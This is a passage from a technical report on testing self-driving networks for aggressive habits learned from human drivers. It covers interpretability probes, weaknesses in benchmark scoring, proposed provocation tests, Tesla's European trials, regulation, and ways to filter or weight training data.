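CW-Net requires its designers to choose the concepts and build them into the planner. A probe allows researchers to test for a property in a network that already exists, without changing it. They write the activity at one moment as a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

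*P*(aggressive) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

A training program sets the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* from labelled examples. If the probe then labels new recordings correctly far more often than chance, the network's activity contains information about the property.

A probe might have helped explain the speeding in Brussels. Tesla's engineers could train one to read the speed limit from the network's activity on streets where they know the limit, then apply it in the 30 km/h zones. A reading of 50 km/h would point to a misread limit, while a reading of 30 with a planned speed of 44 would make a copied habit more likely. The limit on the car's display may not show what the network registered, because a separate part of the software could have produced it.

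Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, trained probes on three networks that forecast how road users will move. Such forecasts help a self-driving car plan, but the networks do not drive the car. The researchers sorted recorded movements into classes, such as low, moderate and high speed, and trained the probes to identify the class from 128 units. For one network, the probe identified the speed class correctly 94.5% of the time on Waymo's recordings and 75.3% on another dataset, Argoverse 2.

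Past speed is one of the inputs to these networks, so it is no surprise that a probe can recover it. Nor does the accuracy prove that the network uses the information in its forecasts. Taş and Wagner tested this with steering vectors, which they call control vectors, a technique that researchers had already used on language models. They collected the activity for many pairs of opposites, such as slow and fast movement, and subtracted one from the other. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then extracted the main direction that the differences have in common. This direction is the steering vector, *v*. While the network is running, the program adds a multiple of it to the activity:

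*h*′ = *h* + τ*v*

A positive τ should make the forecast faster and a negative τ slower. With a refined version of the vector, setting τ to −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%. Between −50% and +50%, the change in speed was almost proportional to τ, with a correlation of 0.993. The forecasts also still fit the road. In one example, a car sped up by the vector took a different route along the available lanes. Steering worked less well on Argoverse 2, where the probe had been less accurate. A simpler version of the vector reached a correlation of 0.877 there, compared with 0.988 on Waymo's data.

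These networks therefore do use the speed vector, but it is hard to separate from others. In the simpler version, it was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector that leads from pedestrians to vehicles. The cosine of 11.5 degrees is 0.98, so steering towards acceleration is almost the same as steering towards speed. All three vectors seem to represent little more than moving faster.

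A vector for aggression could easily turn out to be just a speed vector. In their only experiment on driving style, Taş and Wagner assumed that more aggressive styles result in higher speeds, and they simulated a calmer style by slowing the recorded future movements by about half. Adding the speed vector with τ at −50 then cut the network's average distance error by 64%. This could be useful for forecasting slower traffic, but the test used the same drivers with their movements slowed down. To isolate tailgating, a researcher would need pairs of recordings with the same speed but different headways.

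### Features that nobody labelled

Probes can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that extracts recurring patterns from the activity without labels. It approximates each list of activity *x* as a combination of patterns:

*x* ≈ *Dz*

Each column of *D* is one pattern, usually called a feature, and *z* gives the amount of each feature in the current scene. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while limiting how many entries of *z* are nonzero. Researchers hope that each feature will then have a single meaning, but they still have to work out that meaning, often by looking at the scenes where the feature is most active.

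In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a small planner they had trained on Waymo's recordings. The planner receives one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the previous four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. Many of the features fell into four groups, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. Because the planner is given the direction and the car's past speed, these groups are more a check that the method works than a discovery about driving.

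The researchers also measured how much the features depend on the recent past. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, each combined with three route instructions and two fixed histories of the car's motion. The history alone accounted for 24.0% of the variation in the features, and its combined effects with the image and the route accounted for another 28.2%. These shares depend on how different the two histories were. Much of the effect is surely ordinary, since the plan should differ after braking and after accelerating. Still, the recent past strongly influenced this planner's features, which an emotional tendency would require.

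Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether a feature's response to a scene predicts its effect on driving. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed most. Next they amplified those features and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that becomes more active at a red light helps cause the car to stop, amplifying it should make the planner brake harder. The effect was in the predicted direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect. A feature that became active after every cut-in might likewise have little effect on driving.

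Motzkus and Bernhard obtained a much larger effect with GTRS. They identified a feature that lowered several of the network's predicted scores and set it to zero in every scene, along with two other features closely correlated with it. They tested the modified network on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths using recorded traffic.

| NAVSIM score (higher is better) | All features active | Three features set to zero |
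|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Avoiding collisions that the car causes | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |

In the examples shown, the original network chose risky paths that covered a lot of ground, and the altered one chose more moderate paths that kept to the lane. Of the experiments on driving networks described so far, this one comes closest to finding an aggressive tendency inside a network and switching it off.

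The network probably did not inherit this tendency from people. The score for staying on the drivable area improved most, so the original network had often planned to leave the road, which drivers rarely do. Networks like GTRS learn from calculated scores for progress and safety as well as from human paths, and the risk-taking could come from errors in predicting those scores. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the scores and did not establish what those features represent. They also do not report the effect of zeroing three random features, which would show how much the choice mattered.

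Sparse autoencoders can also miss a habit. In GTRS, the chosen autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activity, but inserting it lowered the overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The small details it discards can therefore affect the driving, and a slight shift towards aggression might be one of them. An autoencoder can also miss rare outbursts, because a pattern that appears in one scene in a thousand adds very little to the total error that training reduces. Even if the autoencoder learns such a feature, researchers may exclude it. Before grouping their features, Gagvani and colleagues removed those that were active very rarely, which might include an anger-like state, and those that were active in most scenes, which might include a constant aggressive style.

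### How to look for an anger-like state

None of these studies looked for an anger-like state in a driving network. The following experiment is a proposal that combines their methods.

A researcher would start with pairs of drives like those described earlier, one provoked and one calm. She would record the network's activity in both drives at the moment when their situations match, subtract the calm activity from the provoked activity, and average the differences over many pairs. The result is a candidate direction, *v*.

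The researcher would then train a probe to distinguish provoked from calm drives. Success on cut-ins alone would show little, because any network with a memory should keep some trace of a recent cut-in. The probe would also have to detect provocations absent from its training data, such as a slow car blocking the lane or a driver who fails to give way. It should not classify equally conspicuous but harmless events as provocations, such as a car merging with plenty of room. If the probe passed both tests, the direction it found in the network would represent something more general than a memory of one manoeuvre.

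Speed needs separate treatment, even though the pairs match on current speed, because the network may already be planning to go faster. If *s* is the direction for speed, scaled to length 1, the researcher can remove it from the candidate:

*v*<sub>rest</sub> = *v* − (*v*·*s*)*s*

If *v* were 11.5 degrees away from the speed direction, as acceleration was in Taş and Wagner's network, removing the part of *v* along the speed direction would leave only 20% of *v*'s length. Any evidence of more than a general tendency to go faster would have to come from that 20%.

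The last step is to intervene in a simulator where the network drives and the other cars react. The researcher would add the direction during calm drives and remove it during provoked ones. Suppose the network normally follows 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead and drops to 0.9 after a cut-in. If removing the direction brings the gap back to 1.7 seconds, the direction accounts for most of the change. If the gap only recovers to 1.0, most of the change has another cause, perhaps a tendency to continue the previous action.

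Removing the direction *v* is more informative than adding it. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a network's driving, so adding *v* could cause tailgating through a mechanism that real provocations never trigger. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much disturbance to expect from size alone.

A positive result would show that provocations trigger an internal state that makes the network drive more aggressively. That state might still not come from angry drivers, because the network could have learned to associate cut-ins, slow cars and failures to give way with dense traffic. The researcher could test for this by checking whether the state is equally active in heavy traffic where nobody has provoked the car.

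The experiment requires access to a network's internal activity, which companies seldom give to outsiders. Gagvani and colleagues have released their code, but their planner would allow only a limited version of the experiment. The planner receives only the current image and four seconds of its own car's motion, so once the offending car leaves the image, the only remaining record of it is any braking or swerving it caused. A network that takes in several seconds of video would suit the experiment better.

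## Which tests could reveal the habit before release?

A developer can find out whether a network tailgates by running it and measuring how closely it follows other cars, without interpreting its internal activity. But most published scores for driving networks measure other things, and some improve when a network copies a tailgater.

### Distance from the human path

One common score is the average displacement error, which is the distance between the network's planned position and the recorded driver's position, averaged over each moment of the path. A lower error counts as better. This is an open-loop test because the plan never affects what happens next.

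Suppose a car merges 10 m ahead at 15 m/s (54 km/h), leaving a headway of 0.67 seconds, and the recorded driver stays that close. A network that plans to do the same has an error of zero. A network that plans to ease off steadily, so that it is 6 m further back after four seconds, is safer but scores worse, with an average error of about 2 m.

*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, gives another reason to distrust displacement error. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, an older dataset that researchers often used for such tests, involve simple straight driving. A network with no camera input matched the best published errors on nuScenes by extrapolating from the car's own motion. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and performance in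 a closed-loop simulator.

### What the NAVSIM score measures

In NAVSIM, the network receives a recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A program then simulates the car following that plan among the other road users and calculates a score from several components. The other road users repeat their recorded movements in version 1, but other vehicles can react to the car in version 2.

| Component | What earns full marks | Version 1 | Version 2 |
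|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Causing none | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Drivable area | Staying on it | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Driving direction | Keeping out of oncoming traffic | – | Multiplier |
| Traffic lights | Obeying them | – | Multiplier |
| Progress | Getting as far as a rule-based planner could safely get | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision | Never coming close to a crash | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
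| Lane keeping | Staying in lane | – | Weight 2 |
| Comfort | Accelerating and braking smoothly | Weight 2 | Two measures, weight 2 each |

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The version 1 score for a scene is

collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road reduces the whole score to zero, while poor comfort removes at most a sixth of it. The time-to-collision component drops to zero if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something at its current speed and direction.

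Neither version has a component for time headway, speed limits or stop signs. In the merging example, staying 10 m behind the other car covers 60 m in four seconds, and easing off covers 54 m. If the rule-based planner could also have covered 60 m, the close follower gets full marks. It passes the time-to-collision check because both cars are travelling at the same speed. The network that eases off scores

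(5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.96

so the tailgater wins again, though by less than it would on displacement error.

The score may also fail to penalize a car for forcing its way into a gap. Version 1 does not count a collision against the car when another vehicle hits it from behind, so a network could cut in sharply enough to cause such a collision without losing points.

The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8 on version 1, and by late 2026 the best networks scored about the same. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2 for its planner. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists 94.8 for DriveZero, a planner that learned without human demonstrations, and 91.7 for iPad, the network whose rear camera turned out not to matter. TransFuser was one of the best networks when the benchmark appeared.

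| NAVSIM version 1 | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| GGDriver | 98.9 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 100 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| iPad | 98.6 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 100 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 100 | 79.2 | 84.0 |

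DriveZero matches the human total score with a different balance of risk and speed. It gains about 2.3 points from extra progress, but loses about 1.7 by failing the time-to-collision check in 4% of scenes and a little more through collisions and leaving the road.

The human drivers got perfect marks partly because of how the scenes were chosen. NAVSIM excludes every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, to filter out labelling errors and ensure that an acceptable solution exists. A driver who failed the time-to-collision check could score at most (5 + 2) / 12 = 0.58, so all such scenes were removed. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the scenes where human aggression would be easiest to see.

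### When the human driver broke the rule too

Version 2 waives a penalty if the recorded driver committed the same violation. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes the rule for each component as

mark used = 1, if the human's mark is 0; otherwise the network's own mark

Cao and colleagues introduced the waiver because some apparent violations come from labelling errors and others are sensible. For example, a driver may briefly enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, and a network shouldn't score zero for doing the same.

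But suppose that the recorded driver goes through a red light and the network plans to follow suit. It covers 90% of the reference distance and earns full marks on everything else, so the weighted part of its score is

(5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.97

The waiver raises the traffic-light multiplier from 0 to 1, which raises the network's total score from 0 to 0.97. A network that stopped at the light would also get a multiplier of 1, so this component can't distinguish the two. The waiver also covers time to collision. If the human driver closed in dangerously on the car ahead, a network that did the same would score 0.97 instead of 0.66.

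According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the waiver does not apply in version 2's second stage, where the network plans again from artificial camera images of nearby positions and speeds. A network that often ran red lights could still lose points in that stage, and the final score multiplies the two stages' scores.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". This is a serious drawback for finding inherited habits, because the waiver excuses the violations that a network shares with people. Developers could calculate the first-stage score both with and without the waiver. Only shared violations can produce a difference, so a large difference would be a reason to check the scenes where the scores differ for copied habits and labelling errors.

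### Paths rated by people

*SimWAM* (2026) describes a score in Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset that compares a network's five-second plan with three reference paths, each of which people have rated from 0 to 10. A plan scores well if it stays close to a path that the raters liked. The dataset has 4,021 segments of unusual driving situations.

In the merging example, raters might give a 9 to a path that drops back and a 5 to one that stays close. A network that stayed close would then score about 5, even if the recorded driver had also stayed close.

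This score can rank planners differently than distance does. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the planner FROST-Drive had a larger average displacement error over five seconds than DrivoR (3.57 m against 2.96 m) but a higher rater score (7.86 against 7.78).

The method depends on raters noticing the habit and objecting to it. Raters who routinely drive one second behind the car ahead may see nothing wrong with a path that does the same. If all three reference paths follow closely, a network has no better path to match. A five-second plan is also too short to show whether a car stays aggressive after a provocation.

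### Letting the network drive

In a closed-loop test, the network's actions affect what happens next. If it follows too closely, it has less time to react when the car in front brakes, and if it forces its way into a gap, another driver may have to brake.

GGDriver's results show how much such a test can add. The design scored 94.2 on NAVSIM. Sun and colleagues also tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where it successfully completed only 45% of the routes. It was weakest at giving way, which could not have been predicted from its NAVSIM score. Demonstrations in CARLA usually come from a program, so this weakness isn't evidence of a human habit.

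Route length affects whether a test can reveal emotional tendencies. The angry drivers in Roidl's study sped for two kilometres, but the Bench2Drive routes are about 150 m long, or 11 seconds at 50 km/h. CARLA's official validation routes average 12.4 km, or about 15 minutes at that speed, which is long enough for a provocation and its aftermath. The newer CARLA tests also enforce minimum speeds, because earlier networks could score well by crawling. This rule is reasonable, but it may favour a network that drives aggressively over one that drives patiently.

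Each closed-loop run logs every vehicle's position and speed, and a program can check that log against traffic rules. For a stop sign, it could check whether the car's speed fell to zero in the last two metres before the line. A car that rolled through at 4 mph would fail. For speeding, the program should take the limit from an accurate map. If it used the limit the car detected, it would pass a car that drove at 44 km/h after misreading a 30 km/h zone as 50, as the Tesla in Brussels did.

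Tailgating is harder to turn into a rule because another car can create a short gap by merging in front. A checker could start a timer when the headway drops below one second and record how long the network takes to restore it. It would also need to count violations that people commonly commit, or it would miss the same ones that NAVSIM's waiver excludes.

### Comparing gaps with those of calm drivers

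Rule checkers flag only driving that crosses a set threshold, so they can miss much aggressive driving, which leaves small but legal margins. Developers can detect this habit by comparing the full distribution of a network's headways (the gaps it leaves to the vehicle ahead) with that of calm human drivers on similar roads, at similar speeds and in similar traffic.

Average headway can hide tailgating, so a test also needs to measure the share of time spent below one second. A network that follows at 1.8 seconds for 95% of the time and at 0.7 seconds for the other 5% has about the same average headway as a driver who always keeps 1.75 seconds.

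A network that tailgates as often as the average driver will look normal if developers compare it with everyone in the dataset. They could instead compare it with drivers who rarely follow closely, and leave out data from the minutes after a cut-in or a long delay.

Gap choice at junctions needs a model that includes waiting time. A simple one gives the probability that the network accepts a gap of *g* seconds after waiting *w* seconds:

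*P*(accept) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*g* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*w*)</sup>)

A program estimates the three constants from the gaps that the network accepted and refused. If *b*<sub>2</sub> is positive, the network accepts shorter gaps the longer it waits. For example, with *b*<sub>0</sub> = −12, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1/15, the network has an even chance of accepting a six-second gap on arrival and a four-second gap after waiting a minute.

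Recordings of human traffic give a distorted estimate of how waiting affects the gaps drivers accept, because bold drivers leave early. In a simulator, the developer can avoid this problem by making the same network wait for any length of time and then offering it the same gap.

### Changing one thing in the scene

A network can also pass a closed-loop test for the wrong reasons. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for such cases by altering scenes and checking whether the planned path changed as it should. Their planner receives a list of objects and a simple map instead of camera images, so they could move or delete a single object without changing anything else.

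The planner scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. On another set of CARLA routes, it scored 74.7, against 73 for the rule-based program it had learned from. Despite these excellent scores, changes to the test scenes showed that it had learned to react to traffic cones. When the researchers moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign, it planned to drive straight into the sign.

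In another experiment, the car was placed closer and closer to the obstacle. The planner kept making roughly the same gradual lane change, which led to a collision at short range. The program it copied had always changed lanes in the same way, so the planner had few other examples to learn from.

These habits came from a program, but the same method could test for habits learned from human drivers. A developer could keep the gap and speeds fixed and change only the type of vehicle ahead, or whether a car in the next lane leaves room to overtake. If the network moves closer only when it has room to overtake, the short headway is probably a way to gain time.

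Camera-based networks are harder to test this way because every change has to look realistic. The technique that Cao and colleagues used for their artificial images can show a recorded street from a new position, but preparing each scene takes one to two hours of computing.

### A provocation test

A developer could use the earlier comparison of calm and provoked drives as a test, for example at a junction where the car has to turn across oncoming traffic.

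In the calm version, the car approaches smoothly and waits at the line for a few seconds. In the delayed version, it waits for a minute because the traffic leaves no usable gap. In the cut-in version, another car cuts in sharply during the approach and then drives away. All three versions then leave the car stationary in the same place, with the same vehicles approaching at the same speeds. The developer records the shortest gap that the network accepts, then the car's headway and speed after the turn.

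A provocation can affect the network directly only while it remains in the network's memory, so the developer should vary the time between the provocation and the decision, from perhaps two seconds to a minute. An effect that lasts longer than the memory would suggest the lock-in described earlier.

Like the proposed probe experiment, the test needs a harmless event for comparison. A reaction would count as angry only if the car kept a smaller safety margin after the provocation than after the harmless event.

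For ordinary shifts in behaviour, a few hundred pairs of runs may be enough. If the difference in accepted gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, 400 pairs give an average with a standard error of

0.5 / √400 = 0.025 seconds

which is precise enough to detect a shift of 0.1 seconds.

None of the benchmarks and experiments described above includes this test. Gagvani and colleagues came closest by varying the motion history they gave their planner, but they measured changes in its internal features rather than in its driving. Other researchers may have run a fuller version, and a company could have done so without publishing the results.

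### How many trials are enough?

A network might react badly to only one provocation in a thousand. An average over 400 pairs would miss this, so the developer needs to count failures instead. A failure might be any run in which the network accepts a gap of less than four seconds.

Suppose that the network passes *n* independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate, *p*, is the rate at which a perfect run would still happen 5% of the time:

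(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For 3,000 trials, the bound *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. For large *n*, it is close to 3 / *n*, so ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even one aggressive reaction per 1,000 provocations may be too many. If a million cars each faced one provocation a day, that rate would produce 1,000 aggressive reactions daily.

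The trials must also be independent. A network that always gives the same output for the same input will pass an identical test 3,000 times if it passes once, so the repeats add no information. Small changes in traffic or weather help only partly, because results at the same junction tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials at each junction and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 30 trials at each of 100 junctions and a ρ of 0.2, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 440 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 150.

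### Tesla's fixed-route tests

Tesla ran a large trial of this general kind on public roads for its European application. Between June and November 2025, its cars made 611 drives on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla counted each encounter with a predefined feature, such as a roundabout or crosswalk, as one test, and recorded more than 230,000 tests. Tesla says it had not trained the system on these routes.

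A test counted as a pass if the car handled the situation safely and legally without the safety driver having to take over, and as a fail if the driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests at stop signs, or 92.9%. Of the 24 types of situation, only staying out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests.

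The stop-sign tests were far from independent. There were about 4.4 per run, so if the six routes had similar numbers of stop signs, the 2,707 tests covered fewer than thirty different signs. Tesla's 95% confidence interval of 91.9% to 93.9% treats every test as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about how the cars would handle other stop signs.

The bigger problem is relying on a person to decide what counts as a failure. A test based on interventions works well for behaviour that alarms safety drivers, but it is weak at detecting habits they share. If the car rolls through an empty junction at walking pace, the safety driver has about a second to notice and may see no reason to intervene, since most people drive that way. The same applies if the car follows another a little too closely.

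A car can exceed a 20 km/h limit by a few kilometres per hour without prompting anyone to take over, but a speed log would still show it. Tesla's cars passed 196 of 199 tests in "living streets", the kind of pedestrian-priority street where the Belgian testers often found the car speeding. These results don't contradict each other, because the streets, dates and probably software versions differed.

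Tesla counted interventions only at the predefined features, and its list included neither following distance nor driving after a provocation. The company could check for both without new test drives if it kept the recordings. It would need to measure following distance along each entire route and compare how the car drove in the minutes after a cut-in with how it drove the rest of the time.

### What approval requires

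Tesla's European application is for a system that a driver supervises. Cars that drive without supervision come under other rules, which mostly set standards for how the car behaves and don't specify how the software must learn that behaviour.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It sets minimum following gaps at lower speeds, such as 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which would rule out constant tailgating at those speeds. It also requires the car to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in, if a competent and careful driver could have done so. A car could meet that requirement and still drive more aggressively for the minute after the cut-in.

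The UN has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, with adoption planned for 2026. It relies heavily on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Assessors examine this argument alongside test results. The assessment would probably cover aggressive driving learned from humans only if the manufacturer or an assessor thought to include it among the hazards.

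Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, and much higher than excusing any violation that a human also committed. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the standard mainly guides rules that are still being prepared.

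Neither Regulation 157 nor the British Act requires a developer to show which habits a network learned from people. Under the British standard, the origin of a habit may not matter, because a careful and competent driver who is cut off by one car doesn't drive aggressively toward the next. But a network with this habit could still have a good safety record if it brakes quickly and rarely crashes, and a regulator who looked only at crash rates would have no reason to refuse approval.

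## Can the habit be removed by changing the training data?

If a test shows that a network tailgates, the developer can try to remove the tailgating from the recordings and retrain the network. How much tailgating the recordings contain depends on who was driving.

### Who drove the data

Public research datasets mostly come from developers' own test cars, usually driven by trained operators. These datasets include few drivers. According to *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), OpenScene, the collection from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, has recordings from just over 16 drivers in Singapore and the United States. If 16 drivers contributed equally and one of them tailgated, that driver would supply about 6% of the data.

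A commercial fleet records ordinary customers, in far greater numbers. Tesla reports that European customers drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025 in cars with active safety features. In a program it calls Golden Manual data collection, the company also has trained operators drive to produce examples for the end-to-end network. They drove 1,953,566 miles in Europe, including 201,507 in Germany and 182,600 in the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the European miles were on highways.

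The operators had no collisions in those miles, but this is only weak evidence that they drove better than customers. At the customers' collision rates on the same mix of roads, they would have averaged about 2.3 collisions, and would have had none about 10% of the time. A clean record is also weak evidence of how closely they followed other cars, since a tailgater can go years without a crash.

European customers drive 8.9 billion miles a year, far more than the two million miles of Golden Manual driving, but most customer driving never reaches the network. Teslarati reports a post in which Musk wrote that only one mile in 10,000 is useful for training. At that rate, a year of European customer driving would yield about 890,000 useful miles. Much of the Golden Manual driving is presumably routine too, so Musk's remark is too imprecise to establish how much of the training data comes from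 each source.

Choosing clips because they are useful could also raise the share of angry driving. Useful clips tend to be unusual, and provocations such as sharp cut-ins are unusual. If angry driving makes up 0.13% of the recordings, as in the earlier hypothetical example, and is ten times as likely to be selected as other driving, it will make up about 1.3% of the training set.

Tesla has also selected clips for quality. In Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, a Tesla engineer says that the network learned only from people who had handled a situation well. Labellers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. Passengers probably give five stars for a smooth ride, and few would deduct a star for a rolling stop at an empty junction. Selecting clips by this standard would remove hard acceleration but keep rolling stops. That fits Tesla's low rate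 of hard acceleration and the company's remark that the network needed special training to stop fully, though other explanations also fit.

### Dropping the aggressive clips

To filter a dataset, a developer defines aggression in measurable terms, such as a headway below one second for more than five seconds. A program then checks every clip and discards the ones that meet the definition. If no simple rule works, the developer can instead use a classifier trained on clips that people have labelled. The developer then trains the network on the remaining clips as usual.

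Suppose that 50,000 of a million clips are aggressive, and that the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the calm clips. It discards 40,000 aggressive clips and 47,500 calm ones, so more than half of what it throws away was fine. The share of aggressive clips falls from 5% to

10,000 / (10,000 + 902,500) = 1.1%

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. If the developer dropped every clip that either detector flagged, only 4% of the aggressive clips would get through, but the developer would lose nearly twice as many calm clips.

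| | No filter | One detector | Two detectors, either can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive clips kept | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Calm clips kept | 950,000 | 902,500 | 857,375 |
| Aggressive share | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Real detectors would do worse than the last column, because both would tend to miss the same mild cases.

Aggressive drivers can also still supply much of the data in particular situations after a filter has reduced their overall share. In the earlier example, they supplied 83% of the recorded moments with a headway below one second. If a filter removed 80% of those moments and 5% of the calm drivers' short headways, aggressive drivers would still supply 51% of the short headways that remained, and the network would still learn more from them than from calm drivers in those situations.

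A stricter rule could make this worse. If the program discarded every clip with a headway below one second, it would also discard clips of calm drivers who eased off after someone merged in front of them. These clips are the best examples of how to respond to a cut-in. The rule should therefore drop a short-headway clip only if the driver didn't try to restore the gap.

Filtering could also remove firm but reasonable driving for the same reason. A sudden lane change with little room behind counts as aggressive under one of Hao and colleagues' rules. That fits a driver who forces his way in to save ten seconds, but it could also fit one who swerves around a fallen ladder or has to join a busy motorway before the slip road ends. If a filter misclassified 80% of emergency manoeuvres as aggressive, a dataset with 1,000 of them would keep 200. A network trained on what remained might brake or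 swerve too late, which would make it more dangerous than before and could even make it look more aggressive.

A filter can also miss mild habits. If it drops clips in which the car exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 km/h, it will keep every clip of a driver who always goes 8 km/h over. In Su and colleagues' pooled studies, aggressive drivers were only about 5 km/h faster than the control group, so a threshold could remove the extremes and leave most of that difference.

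Zimmerlin and colleagues removed about half of a driving network's training data without lowering its test score, although they filtered for redundancy, not aggression. They kept every frame in which the demonstrator's target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or its planned path turned by more than 0.5 degrees, about 40% of the total, plus a random 14% of the rest. After training for twice as many passes through the smaller dataset, the network scored 5.6 out of 100 on CARLA's long and difficult official test routes, compared with 5.2 without filtering.

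A filter like this could accidentally change the mix of habits in human recordings. A driver who tailgates at a steady speed produces long runs of nearly identical frames, and the filter would drop most of them but keep nearly all the frames in which someone accelerates hard.

### Counting the better clips more

Weighting keeps every clip but reduces the influence of the poor ones. The approach of using confidence scores for this goes back to Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. They assume that a fraction α of the recorded moments come from an ideal demonstrator and the rest from worse ones. Each moment *x* has a confidence score *r*(*x*), the probability that it came from the ideal demonstrator. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of ideal behaviour:

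*p*<sub>ideal</sub>(*x*) = *r*(*x*) *p*(*x*) / α

Here *p*(*x*) is the distribution of all the recordings. If the scores are right, weighting each moment in proportion to its score therefore makes a mixed dataset act like one that contains only ideal driving.

People can't score millions of clips, so Wu and colleagues score only a sample. In one of their two methods, a classifier learns from the sample and predicts scores for the remaining data. These scores then weight the data for training with GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier. The other method mixes the network's own behaviour with behaviour known to be poor, in the proportions found in the recordings, without scoring the remaining data. It trains the network until the mixture matches the recordings. Since the mixture already includes the poor behaviour, it matches only if the network's own behaviour is good.

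The researchers tested both methods on simulated robots. A third of the demonstrations came from a fully trained program and the rest from two half-trained versions of it. A classifier stood in for human scorers and rated 20% of the data. Both methods did much better than GAIL without weights, and the second came close to ideal performance on four tasks. Adding random errors to the scores reduced performance only slightly. But human scorers who all tolerate close following would make errors in the same direction, which adding random errors doesn't test.

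A driving example shows what weights can and can't do. Suppose again that 20% of drivers follow at 0.7 seconds and 80% at 1.8 seconds, and that their clips get scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The tailgaters' share of the total weight is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

A network that averages would then follow at 1.77 seconds instead of 1.58. At the stop sign, where 0.5% of drivers stop fully, the same scores would raise the weight of full stops to 4.3%. For full stops to outweigh rolling ones, each rolling clip would have to count less than 1/199 as much as a clip with a full stop. With rolling clips weighted that low, the network would be learning about stop signs from very few drivers.

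Later methods are meant to work without human scores. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts each clip's weight during training. The network learns from the weighted clips, a separate measure grades the result, and the program changes the weights to improve the grade. For driving, the results would depend heavily on that measure. If it ignored following distance, as NAVSIM's score does, tailgating itself would not lower a clip's weight.

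Such a method can also go wrong when poor demonstrations are the most common kind, as with rolling stops. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that the estimated confidence is then likely to drift towards the poor demonstrations. Weights based on something other than quality can also do harm. Zimmerlin and colleagues' networks ignored brief stops because the weights favoured rare speeds.

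### Asking for the calm style

A network trained by ordinary cloning learns *p*(*a* | *s*), the mixture of everything drivers do in a situation. With conditioning, the developer labels each clip with a style, *z*, and gives the label to the network as an extra input during training. The network then learns *p*(*a* | *s*, *z*), a separate way of driving for each style. When the car drives, the developer sets *z* to "calm". The developer doesn't have to remove any clips, so the network can still learn about road layouts and signals from the aggressive drivers.

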